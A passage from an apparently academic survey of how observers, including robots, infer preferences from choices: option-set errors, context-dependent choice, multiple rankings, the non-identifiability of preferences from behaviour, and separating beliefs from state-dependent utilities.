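The table has no row for cases where the person lacked the best route and the robot's only mistake was leaving out options, because neither set would then contain that route. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes did not make the robot's behavior worse. The average for the last kind is high because a few cases were very bad, with regret as high as 24.7.

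In one example, a person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the slightly better one. The robot didn't know about the other bad route and wrongly assumed that the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. Because the chosen route was the worst in the robot's assumed set, the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys, when the person actually disliked both. If the robot had known about the other bad route, it would have had some evidence that the person preferred less lava.

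The first two kinds of mistake cancel out exactly. If the best route is in both the true set and the assumed set, the person picks it from either one, so swapping the sets doesn't change what the robot observes. The swap only reverses which inference is correct and which is mistaken, so whatever the robot loses by one mistake it gains by the opposite one. Still, leaving out options tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding them tended to make it underconfident.

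Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large option set, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But assuming a large set also causes the error about the peanuts. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they showed the robot a long route through lava, although a route that ended elsewhere could have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that they had considered other routes too and drew badly wrong conclusions, with a regret of 0.67. The researchers chose most of the option sets at random, so their averages don't show how often people's actual habits of attention would cause such errors.

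A robot can also allow for several possible option sets instead of assuming one. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the shopper having overlooked the plain peanuts. A shopper who prefers the flashy pack would then buy it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.87. One who prefers the plain pack would buy the flashy one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.63. After seeing the purchase, the robot should assign a probability of 58 per cent to the shopper preferring the flashy pack, compared with 73 per cent if it had assumed the shopper saw both.

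## Choices that depend on what else is on offer

Someone who chooses x when the only other option is y may choose y when a third option is added. A single ranking without ties can't fit both choices. Inattention may explain the switch, but people who notice every option sometimes switch too, and they may have good reasons.

### When a third option reverses a choice

The standard example comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her behavior isn't strange, but it violates the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over the apple in one case and the same apple over nothing in the other. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such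 as the person's aims, values or norms.

The option set can also give the agent information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) explain this by distinguishing the items on offer from their consequences. Suppose tea in a drug-free house has a utility of 1 for him, staying at home 0, and tea in a house where people use cocaine −3. He should accept the invitation if he thinks the probability that the house is drug-free is above 3/4. The offer of cocaine reduces that probability to zero, so he stays at home, even though his preferences between the consequences haven't changed.

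Sometimes a third option changes choices without involving a norm or any obvious information. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that people became more likely to choose an option when the experimenters added a *decoy*, which was clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. *Minimal Rationalizations* (Kopylov, 2019) gives the example of a restaurant that sells small and large portions of French fries. If it adds a medium portion at the price of the large one, nobody has a reason to buy the medium, but more people may buy the large. Such an increase violates regularity, so no random utility model can explain it. However, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that the effect appeared when numbers described every feature of the options, but typically not when people saw a picture or tried the product.

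These cases support different conclusions, though they would look much the same to an observer who knew the options only as x, y and z. The guest likes apples and would take one if it were polite. The visitor has stable preferences and learned something about the house. The customer who switches to large fries may have no settled preference between small and large.

### Redescribing the options

One response is that the guest never chose between the same things twice. "The last apple" and "an apple that leaves another in the basket" are different options. She prefers the second to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to the first, which fits both of her choices.

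It is difficult to know how finely to describe the options because, as with the cafeteria meals, finer descriptions make one choice less informative about another. At the extreme, each option includes a description of the whole option set, such as "an apple from a basket with two apples and a pear", and no option appears in two sets. For example, four foods form 11 option sets with at least two members, and labeling each food by its set turns the four options into 28. An observer who had seen choices from ten of the sets could then predict nothing about the choice from the eleventh.

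In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, so the guest can reasonably care whether an apple is the last one, and the observer may count taking the last apple and taking one of several as different options. But a large portion of fries is no better or worse because the menu also lists a medium one. By Broome's test, the observer has to count it as the same option on both menus, and the customer is inconsistent. These verdicts seem right, but the observer has to decide what it is rational to care about and can't learn that from the choices.

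Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, assume that a person focuses on some properties of the options and chooses the option whose properties they like best. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being an apple. Others depend on the context, such as whether taking the option would break a social norm. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about a biscuit, noting that people care whether taking it would be polite, which isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit.

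Two properties are enough to explain the apple case. The guest likes apples, but she cares more about following the rule against taking the last one. Because these properties recur in other situations, this account makes predictions that the fully labeled options don't, such as that she should take an apple from a basket of five. The account can also turn out to be wrong. Her two choices don't show whether she avoids taking the last apple or the last piece of fruit. If she also likes pears, offering her a basket with one apple and one pear would help distinguish the two rules. She would take nothing if her rule covered the last of each kind, but would take one if it covered only the last piece of fruit.

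Dietrich and List also allow the properties a person focuses on to change with the context, which helps explain why a question's wording can affect the answer. But if the observer may choose a new set of properties for every context, the original problem returns. The approach restricts redescription only if a few properties must explain many choices.

### Norms and excuses

Bossert and Suzumura keep the original options and list the choices that a norm forbids. The chosen option then has to rank at least as high as the other permitted options, but not necessarily as high as the forbidden ones. The norm forbids taking the last apple, so we can't infer the guest's preference from her first choice. Her second choice shows that she ranks taking an apple at least as high as taking nothing.

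The framework allows any list of forbidden choices. This generality is useful for theory, but an observer who wrote the list after seeing the guest's choices could forbid everything she didn't take, and her behavior would then fit any preference. The observer therefore needs independent evidence of the norm, such as what people say about good manners.

Some norms concern a person's reasons instead of particular options. Ridout (2021), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, describes a person who can take a 50 per cent chance of $10 for himself, send $6 to charity for certain, or send the charity a 25 per cent chance of $24. He wants the money but doesn't want to look selfish. If the only alternative is the certain donation, he can take the chance of $10 and pretend to like risk. If the only alternative is the risky donation, he can take the chance of $10 and pretend to dislike risk. Neither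 excuse works when all three options are available, because someone who liked risk would choose the risky donation and someone who disliked it would choose the certain one, so he may give to charity.

Ridout's model assumes that such a person has one true preference and a set of acceptable preferences. He considers only options that would be best under at least one acceptable preference, and takes the one he likes most. She applies this to a person choosing where to watch a film:

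| Available | Choice |
|---|---|
| Film A alone, or film B alone | film A alone |
| Film B alone, or film A beside a disabled stranger | film B alone |
| Film A alone, or film A beside the stranger | film A beside the stranger |
| All three | film B alone |

The agent seems to want to avoid the stranger, but does so only when he can pretend to be choosing a film. Several models, including the limited attention model of Masatlioglu and colleagues, also allow the opposite conclusion, that he would rather watch film A beside the stranger than alone.

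Ridout identifies a single preference by assuming that choices reflect preferences unless there is evidence that they don't. The agent chooses film A alone over film B alone, but switches to film B alone when he could also watch film A beside the stranger. The added option must have made it hard to justify watching film A alone. That is also hard to justify when the only options are the two film A seats, so his choice between them doesn't reveal his preference. His other two choices between pairs do reveal his preferences, and they imply that he likes film A alone best, then film B alone, then film A beside the stranger. Ridout shows that if the data fit her model, choices from pairs, and from triples whose pairs form a cycle, are always enough to identify one preference in this way.

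The film example uses the most common choices in a 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues. Ridout notes that the experiment's data also fit a random utility model, in which nobody needs an excuse. The most common choices in a group may form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking, so they aren't good evidence of how any one person decides.

### Several rankings at once

A person whose choices don't fit one ranking may be using different rankings in different situations. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings an observer needs so that every choice is the best available option under at least one of them.

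Explaining a person's choices among n options never takes more than n − 1 rankings. Let b be any option the person doesn't choose from the full set. For each other option, one ranking puts that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If they choose b, at least one option must be missing, because they don't choose b from the full set. A ranking with a missing option first then explains the choice, because b is the best of what remains.

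With four options, there are 20,736 possible ways to choose one option from each of the 11 sets of two or more options. Only 24 of these fit a single ranking, but all of them can be explained using three rankings. An observer who allows three rankings therefore learns nothing from a perfect fit.

The polite guest shows how artificial the rankings can be. Call the apples 1 and 2. If she takes apple 1 when both are available and nothing when only apple 1 is, her choices fit these two rankings:

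- apple 1, nothing, apple 2
- apple 2, nothing, apple 1

On this account, she declines the only apple because she is following the second ranking and would rather have had the other apple. A more natural account also uses two rankings, so counting rankings doesn't favor either account. One of its rankings applies to baskets with a single apple and ranks taking nothing first, while the other applies to baskets with more than one and ranks apples first.

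A good fit is stronger evidence when there are many options and few rankings. Kalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of options, n, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero. So if an observer has seen enough of a person's choices among 50 options, and two rankings explain them, the person is unlikely to be choosing at random.

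The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices doesn't reliably measure how simple their method is. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid seeming greedy. If the slices are a, b, c and d, from largest to smallest, two rankings (badc and cdab) explain every choice. With n slices, this habit requires log2(n) rankings, rounded up, so 1,000 slices require ten, although we can describe the habit in one sentence. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs even more, between 41 and 91 rankings for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and agree with Sen that if the observer knows the person worries about seeming greedy, the description of the options should include this.

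Kopylov adds that the model has no rule for when each ranking applies, and that the smallest collection of rankings usually isn't unique. He proposes a stricter requirement for data that show every option a person sometimes chooses. These must be exactly the options that are best under at least one ranking. At least 95 per cent of the choice patterns that meet this requirement with two rankings do so with only one pair.

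Other models combine several utility functions in each choice instead of switching between them. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* finds that in such models, under an assumption about how the functions combine, five utility functions are generally enough to account for each "mistake".

### Telling several preferences from error

A person with one ranking who occasionally makes a mistake may appear to have several. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, deals with this by charging the observer for each extra ranking. The observer chooses the number of rankings k that minimizes

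k + λ × (the number of choices that the best k rankings leave unexplained).

An extra ranking is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ further choices. If λ is above 1, explaining even one more choice justifies another ranking, and the method gives the same answer as Kalai and colleagues' method. If λ is very small, the observer keeps one ranking and treats every choice it doesn't explain as an error.

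Liang applies this to a study by Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur of the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. They found that five rankings were enough to explain every household's purchases, but the fifth accounted for only eight households. If λ is 0.1, a ranking has to explain more than ten households to be kept, so the observer drops the fifth and treats its eight households as errors.

Liang proves that, given enough data, the method finds the true number of rankings with high probability if errors are rare and the rankings are few and lead to sufficiently different choices. It works because real differences in preference produce the same inconsistencies repeatedly, whereas errors tend to be isolated. But to choose λ, the observer needs some idea of the error rate, because when errors are more common, each ranking requires more evidence.

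Even without errors, the observer may undercount the rankings a person uses. Suppose someone uses the rankings abc, acb and cba in different situations. Every choice they make is also best under abc or cba, so the observer will find at most two rankings. Two rankings that disagree only about the bottom two options are also hard to tell apart, because they lead to different choices only when those two are the only options on offer.

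Finding the right number of rankings doesn't identify them either. Kopylov reports that one of Liang's results implies that a set of two or more rankings is never unique in the model of Kalai and colleagues, unless it consists of two exactly opposite rankings. Liang therefore suggests trying to learn only which choices the person's rankings would allow, which is enough to say what the person might do but not why.

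### Partial data can pass a test that no full data could pass

A ranking that fits the observed choices also gives a choice from every other option set. Models of less rational choice don't always have this property. De Clippel and Rozen (2012) show in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets* that such a model can explain every observed choice even when no choice the person could make from some unobserved option set would fit it.

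Their clearest example uses *shortlisting*, a model by Manzini and Mariotti in which a person applies two criteria in turn. They eliminate any option that another available option beats on the first criterion, then take the remaining option that beats the others on the second. Neither criterion has to be transitive or compare every pair. Suppose the observer sees these choices:

| Option set | Choice | Option set | Choice |
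|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | {a, b, d} | b |
| {b, c} | b | {b, c, f} | c |
| {a, c} | c | {a, c, e} | a |

The top row shows that when a and b are both available, the person sometimes takes a and sometimes takes b. Neither can beat the other on the first criterion, because the loser would never be chosen when both were available. The choice from {a, b} must therefore come from the second criterion, which favors a. But the person takes b when d is added, so d must beat a on the first criterion.

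By the same reasoning, the second criterion favors b over c, and f eliminates b. It also favors c over a, and e eliminates c. These two criteria explain all six choices. A researcher who checked only the observed option sets would conclude that the person uses shortlisting.

Suppose the person faces {a, b, c}. The first criterion doesn't rank any of the three against another, so it eliminates nothing. The second criterion favors a over b, b over c and c over a, so none beats both of the others. The model therefore predicts no choice, but the person has to take something. Shortlisting can't produce any complete set of choices that includes these six, so the observer should reject the model without seeing another choice.

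The problem can arise even when only one choice is missing. In another example, de Clippel and Rozen give choices from every pair and triple of four options, but not from the full set. These ten choices fit a model in which people first discard inferior categories of options, but adding any of the four possible choices from the full set makes the data inconsistent with the model. Before using a model to predict a choice, an observer therefore has to check that the model could produce that choice together with all those already seen. If no possible choice passes this check, the data have already refuted the model.

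### Types of decision maker in a crowd

An observer may have several theories of how people choose and want to know how many people follow each one. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study what this requires when the observer sees only the share of a crowd that chose each option from a single option set. The observer knows which options each type might choose (vegans, for instance, never choose meat), but not the exact probabilities.

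Their condition is that the observer can match each type to a different option that it might choose. There must therefore be at least as many options as types. Suppose a shop sells apples, pears and peaches to three types of customer:

| Type | Might choose | Matched with |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | apples | apples |
| Customers who look at part of the display | apples or peaches | peaches |
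| Customers who look at everything | apples, pears or peaches | pears |

A match exists, so different mixtures of types lead to different shares of each fruit. If two types both chose only apples, no match would exist and we couldn't tell them apart from any sales figures. When several matches are possible, the shares still determine the mixture except in special cases, such as when two types choose with identical probabilities.

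The condition shows that the sales figures could reveal the mixture, but the observer also needs each type's choice probabilities to calculate it. Suppose 60 per cent of customers buy apples, 10 per cent pears and 30 per cent peaches, and only customers who look at everything buy pears. Those customers make up 30 per cent of the crowd if they buy each fruit equally often, but only 20 per cent if they buy pears half the time. Kops and colleagues show that, under further conditions, an observer who sees choices on several occasions can recover both the mixture and the probabilities.

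### When the decision procedure is unknown too

All these methods assume something about how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without any such assumption. They describe an agent by a *reward function*, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer tries to infer both the reward function and the planner from behavior alone.

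Suppose Ann always takes an apple if there is one, and otherwise a pear if there is one. She may rank apples first, pears second and peaches third, and take the best fruit available. Or she may have the opposite ranking and always take the worst. Both explanations predict the same choice from every bowl, so seeing her choose from more bowls can't show which is right. If her planner ignores her preferences and just follows the rule "apple, then pear, then peach", she could have any preferences.

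The earlier problems came from missing data, but this one remains even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function still fits that behavior. Whatever the observer then does on the agent's behalf, the result is at least half as bad, under some possible reward function, as the worst mistake the observer could have made.

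In science, people often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They first show that this doesn't rule out some absurd explanations of Ann's behavior:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what Ann does, whatever the rewards | zero for everything |
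| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else |

A short program can apply a planner to a reward function, so any pair that explains Ann's behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the simplest description of the behavior itself. But a program that describes her behavior needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

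Choosing the simplest explanation also can't establish whether Ann wants what she takes or wants to avoid it. A program that produces her true planner and reward function needs only a short addition to reverse the sign of both, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

These results depend on the programming language, because the true explanation could have the shortest program in a language designed to make it short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, the true explanation and its opposite remain about equally simple.

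### Which extra assumptions are enough

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about preferences and rationality that people didn't learn from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for the smallest set of these that would make it possible to identify an agent's preferences from its choices.

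*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people make only random errors can't explain why students so often err in this direction. One who assumes the wrong bias may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

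Shah and colleagues begin by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This prevents the observer from explaining each choice with a different planner, but it isn't enough, because a person who always does the worst thing also plans consistently. They therefore consider two additions. The observer can assume that the person is close to rational, which rules out always doing the worst thing. Or the observer can learn how the person plans from tasks where their goals are already known, and apply the result to other tasks.

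Knowing some of Ann's goals would help the observer infer her other preferences. Suppose the observer is sure that she prefers ripe fruit to rotten fruit, and sees her take the ripe fruit. If she uses the same planner for all fruit, she doesn't take what she likes least when choosing between apples and pears either, so her choice of apples shows that she prefers them. But her choices can't confirm that she uses the same planner for both choices.

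Assuming that Ann is nearly rational doesn't exclude the reward function that gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does, because by that standard she is perfectly rational. The observer also has to restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that it depends on what she gets and not on whether she would take the action.

Shah and colleagues tested both additions on simulated agents that moved around a grid towards good squares and away from bad ones. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer which squares the agents liked. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this hurt the results more than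 learning the biases helped them. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, observers will need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects the reading that nobody can ever know what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples of preferences and biases would be enough for a learning algorithm to distinguish the two. It could then use everything people have written about their wants and mistakes. Without those examples, the writing is only more behavior to explain, since a person may say "I prefer peace" for many reasons other than preferring it. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few examples don't generalize, and the algorithm fails on unfamiliar cases. Armstrong doesn't settle which scenario is right.

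Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who keeps putting off exercise may still approve of a plan that makes them do it. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from a bias in the action, the approval, or both. The observer would then need fewer assumptions, but would still have to assume that preferences don't change between acting and approving, and decide which of the two is less biased.

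Another approach is to look at how the agent makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her decision. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she matched the bet because the chance of winning was high or because it was low. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards, Bob's confidence and the chance of winning, and those parts aren't labeled in a human brain.

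## Separating preferences from beliefs

So far we have assumed that Ann knows what she will get from each option. Often she doesn't, because the result depends on something uncertain, such as the weather. Decision theorists call each way things might turn out a *state*. Suppose Ann assigns each state s a probability p(s), and option x would give her a utility of u(x, s) in that state. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

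EU(x) = Σ p(s) × u(x, s), where the sum runs over every state s.

Even an observer who is sure that Ann follows this rule can't separate her probabilities from her utilities using her choices alone, because those choices depend only on the products of the two. A state may weigh heavily in her decision because she thinks it likely, or because she cares a lot about what happens in it.

### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

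Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers Ann's utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 4. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. Ben thinks it is 0.2, but getting wet lowers his utility by 16. Neither minds carrying an umbrella when it rains.

| | Probability of rain | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost of carrying the umbrella | Expected cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
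| Ann | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 16 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 |

For both, the umbrella's expected benefit is four times its expected burden, so both take it. Offering them heavier umbrellas doesn't help the observer. If the burden of carrying one is m instead of 1, Ann takes it when 0.5m is less than 2 and Ben when 0.8m is less than 3.2, so both stop taking it when m reaches 4.

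The same method works in general. If we multiply each state's probability by any positive factor k(s) and divide all the utilities in that state by the same factor, the products of probability and utility don't change. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so we divide them all by their sum, K. This divides every option's expected utility by K, which leaves the options in the same order.

We can turn Ann into Ben with a factor of 1 for rain and 4 for dry weather. Multiplying her probabilities by these factors gives 0.5 and 2, or 0.2 and 0.8 after dividing by 2.5. Dividing her losses by the same factors leaves the loss from getting wet at 4 and reduces the loss from carrying the umbrella on a dry day to 1/4. Multiplying both losses by 4, which also changes no choices, gives Ben's.

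The observer can use this method to explain Ann's choices with any probabilities that give every state a positive probability. Choice probabilities don't help either, because under the logit rule they depend on differences in expected utility, and multiplying all the new utilities by K restores the original differences. The observer also can't tell whether Ann likes rainy days as such, because she gets the same weather whether or not she takes the umbrella.

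### Bets and state-dependent utility

One remedy is to offer Ann and Ben a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If a dollar is worth the same to them in any weather, Ann will pay up to 50 cents for the ticket and Ben up to 20 cents, which reveals the probability each assigns to rain.

But suppose Ben needs a taxi when it rains, so a dollar is worth four times as much to him then. At a price of 50 cents, his expected gain is 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.4 and his expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. He will therefore pay up to 50 cents, just like Ann. When the value of a prize depends on the state, economists say the agent has *state-dependent utility*.

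An observer may not even be able to tell which prize has the same value in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives an example that goes back to Mark Schervish and colleagues, in which an exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and $2 if the candidate loses, and Ann is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if the candidate wins and one that pays $1 if the candidate loses. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers that Ann gives the candidate a 1/2 probability of winning. But Ann values a bet that pays one euro if the candidate loses as much as one that pays two euros if the candidate wins, so an observer who assumes that euros have a constant value infers a probability of 1/3.

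Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard account of how choices reveal probabilities, yields a unique probability only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the choices alone don't determine a unique probability. Before Savage, Frank Ramsey had proposed starting with events that the agent doesn't care about. Baccelli objects that bets can't show which events those are, so Ramsey's approach also avoids the problem by assumption.

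The error can be large. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example from letters between Savage and Robert Aumann. A man is paralyzed, and his wife thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way concludes that she puts his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. In fact she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they can then enjoy it together.

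Some theorists reply that the mistake is harmless, since both accounts predict the same insurance choices. Tsakas objects that people use beliefs for other purposes. For example, the husband's employer might rely on his wife's opinion of his chance of recovery, and renew his contract only if that chance is above 80 per cent. The employer would then need to know what she actually believes.

Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same flaw. Under a *quadratic scoring rule*, the wife names a probability and receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of her error. If money were worth the same to her in both states, she would do best to report her true belief. In the example, money is worth much more to her if her husband recovers, so she does best to report 90 per cent.

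### Betting on something else

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) proposes asking about a second event that matters to the agent only through the first. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled she doesn't care which he received. The observer can therefore offer her some bets on whether he received the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each group of bets, money is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses.

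Suppose her bets show that she would put the probability that he got the drug at 80 per cent if he recovered and at 40 per cent if he didn't. The overall probability that he got the drug must be 50 per cent. If x is the probability of recovery during the trial, then 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of getting the placebo gives 10 per cent, which is the probability she gives to his recovering without the drug.

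The method assumes that she accepts the 50 per cent figure, that a placebo wouldn't affect her husband's recovery, and that the drug has no side effects she would care about. Her choices can't confirm these assumptions, but they can show whether she thinks the drug makes any difference. The method also requires that she does, because otherwise the equation for x has no unique solution. Tsakas argues that the observer can look for a second event for which the assumptions are plausible, such as whether the husband carries a gene related to recovery.

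Earlier proposals required more of the agent or the observer. Edi Karni's 1999 method approaches the true belief only as the prizes become extremely large. Other theorists ask people to choose as if the states had specified probabilities, which makes the choices hypothetical. Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini argued that choices can separate beliefs from utilities only if the agent can influence the state, since the effort Ann makes to bring about a state is further evidence of how much she values it. Baccelli denies that such influence is necessary, and argues in another paper (2019) that it isn't generally sufficient.

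He also argues that the problem affects other theories less than it affects expected utility. In max–min expected utility, for example, rescaling divides each of the agent's probability distributions by its own sum, and the agent's choices can change if those sums differ.

### What new information reveals

An observer can use a weather forecast to tell Ann and Ben apart if both adopt it as their own belief. If the forecast puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent, leaving the umbrella has an expected cost of 0.4 for Ann and 1.6 for Ben, while carrying it costs each of them 0.9. Ann leaves it and Ben takes it. By varying the forecast, the observer can find the probability at which each switches and calculate how much each minds getting wet. Ann switches at 22.5 per cent and Ben at about 6 per cent.

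This may fail if Ann and Ben treat the forecast as just one more piece of evidence. Suppose the forecast is either "rain" or "dry", and is right 80 per cent of the time in either weather. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Ann's odds rise from 1 to 4, and Ben's from 1/4 to 1. For both, the umbrella's expected benefit is now 16 times its expected cost, so they still make the same choices.

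The observer can learn more from how often the forecast changes Ann's and Ben's choices. Suppose the umbrella is so heavy that carrying it on a dry day lowers their payoff by 8. Both would then take it only after a forecast of rain. They would do so on 50 per cent of days if it rains as often as Ann thinks, and on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of days if it rains as often as Ben thinks. An observer who knows the forecast's accuracy can calculate the probability of rain from these frequencies.

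Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves a general result on when choice probabilities identify both an agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities. Choice probabilities under one source of information are enough if the observer knows how the agent's information relates to the states. Otherwise, the observer needs choice probabilities under two sources, one strictly more informative than the other. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Lu, gives the main assumptions that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that information changes its beliefs but not its tastes.

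One application is the study of discrimination. An employer might reject applicants from some group because he dislikes them or because he believes they would do the job less well. UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* explains that extra information about applicants would affect hiring differently in the two cases. For loans, a researcher could compare approval rates before and after a bank introduces automated credit scoring.

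The assumption about tastes fails if, for example, an interview makes the employer like an applicant more without changing his view of her ability. The method also needs many similar choices. Tsakas notes that it therefore can't reveal what someone believes about a one-off event such as the next presidential election.

The observer's calculation can also miss false beliefs. How often Ann and Ben hear a forecast of rain depends on how often it rains. If they live in the same town, they will carry the heavy umbrella equally often, and the calculation will give the town's true frequency of rain, whatever either of them believes. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2021), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, identify a related problem in studies of discrimination, which can confuse dislike of a group with inaccurate beliefs about it. Rambachan (2022) gives assumptions under which an observer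 can detect systematic prediction mistakes by doctors, judges and managers without knowing their preferences.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Uncertainty makes an agent's preferences easier to identify if the observer knows the probabilities on which the agent acts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveler. Nobody would quarantine a traveler with a perfectly accurate negative test, so releasing that traveler reveals nothing about how the official weighs freedom against public health. But if the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, officials who weigh the two differently may make different decisions.

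Laidlaw and Russell call the task of inferring costs from such decisions *inverse decision theory*. Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy traveler and 1 − c the cost of releasing an infected one. We can rewrite any costs in this form as long as a right decision is always better than a wrong one. If the probability of infection is q, the expected cost is (1 − q)c for quarantine and q(1 − c) for release. The official should quarantine the traveler when q is at least c, so the observer only has to find this threshold.

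To find it, the observer needs cases close to the threshold on both sides. Suppose the chance that a case falls within ε above c is at least p_c × ε, and the same is true below c. The observer can then estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. The reason is that an estimate that fits all the decisions can miss by more than ε only if no case fell within ε of c on one side. For each side, the chance that all m cases fall elsewhere is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−p_c ε m). Doubling this covers both sides, and setting the result equal to δ gives the bound.

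If all values of q are equally common, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. If there is no uncertainty, q is always 0 or 1, and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

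The agent doesn't have to use all the evidence. An emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same bound applies, with q recalculated from those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, Laidlaw and Russell can still guarantee a good estimate under further conditions. The number of decisions needed then grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the error ε takes about four times as many. An observer could also estimate separate thresholds for patients with and without insurance, to check whether the doctor treats them alike.

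This doesn't solve the original problem, because the observer has to know the agent's probabilities. Suppose Ben always puts the odds of rain at a quarter of their true value, and getting wet is a loss of 16 for him. He takes the light umbrella in exactly the same weather as someone with accurate beliefs for whom getting wet is a loss of 4. An observer who assumed Ben's beliefs were accurate would estimate his threshold at 0.2, when it is about 0.06, and seeing more of his decisions would make the observer more confident in the wrong figure.

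### Inferring preferences from mistaken agents

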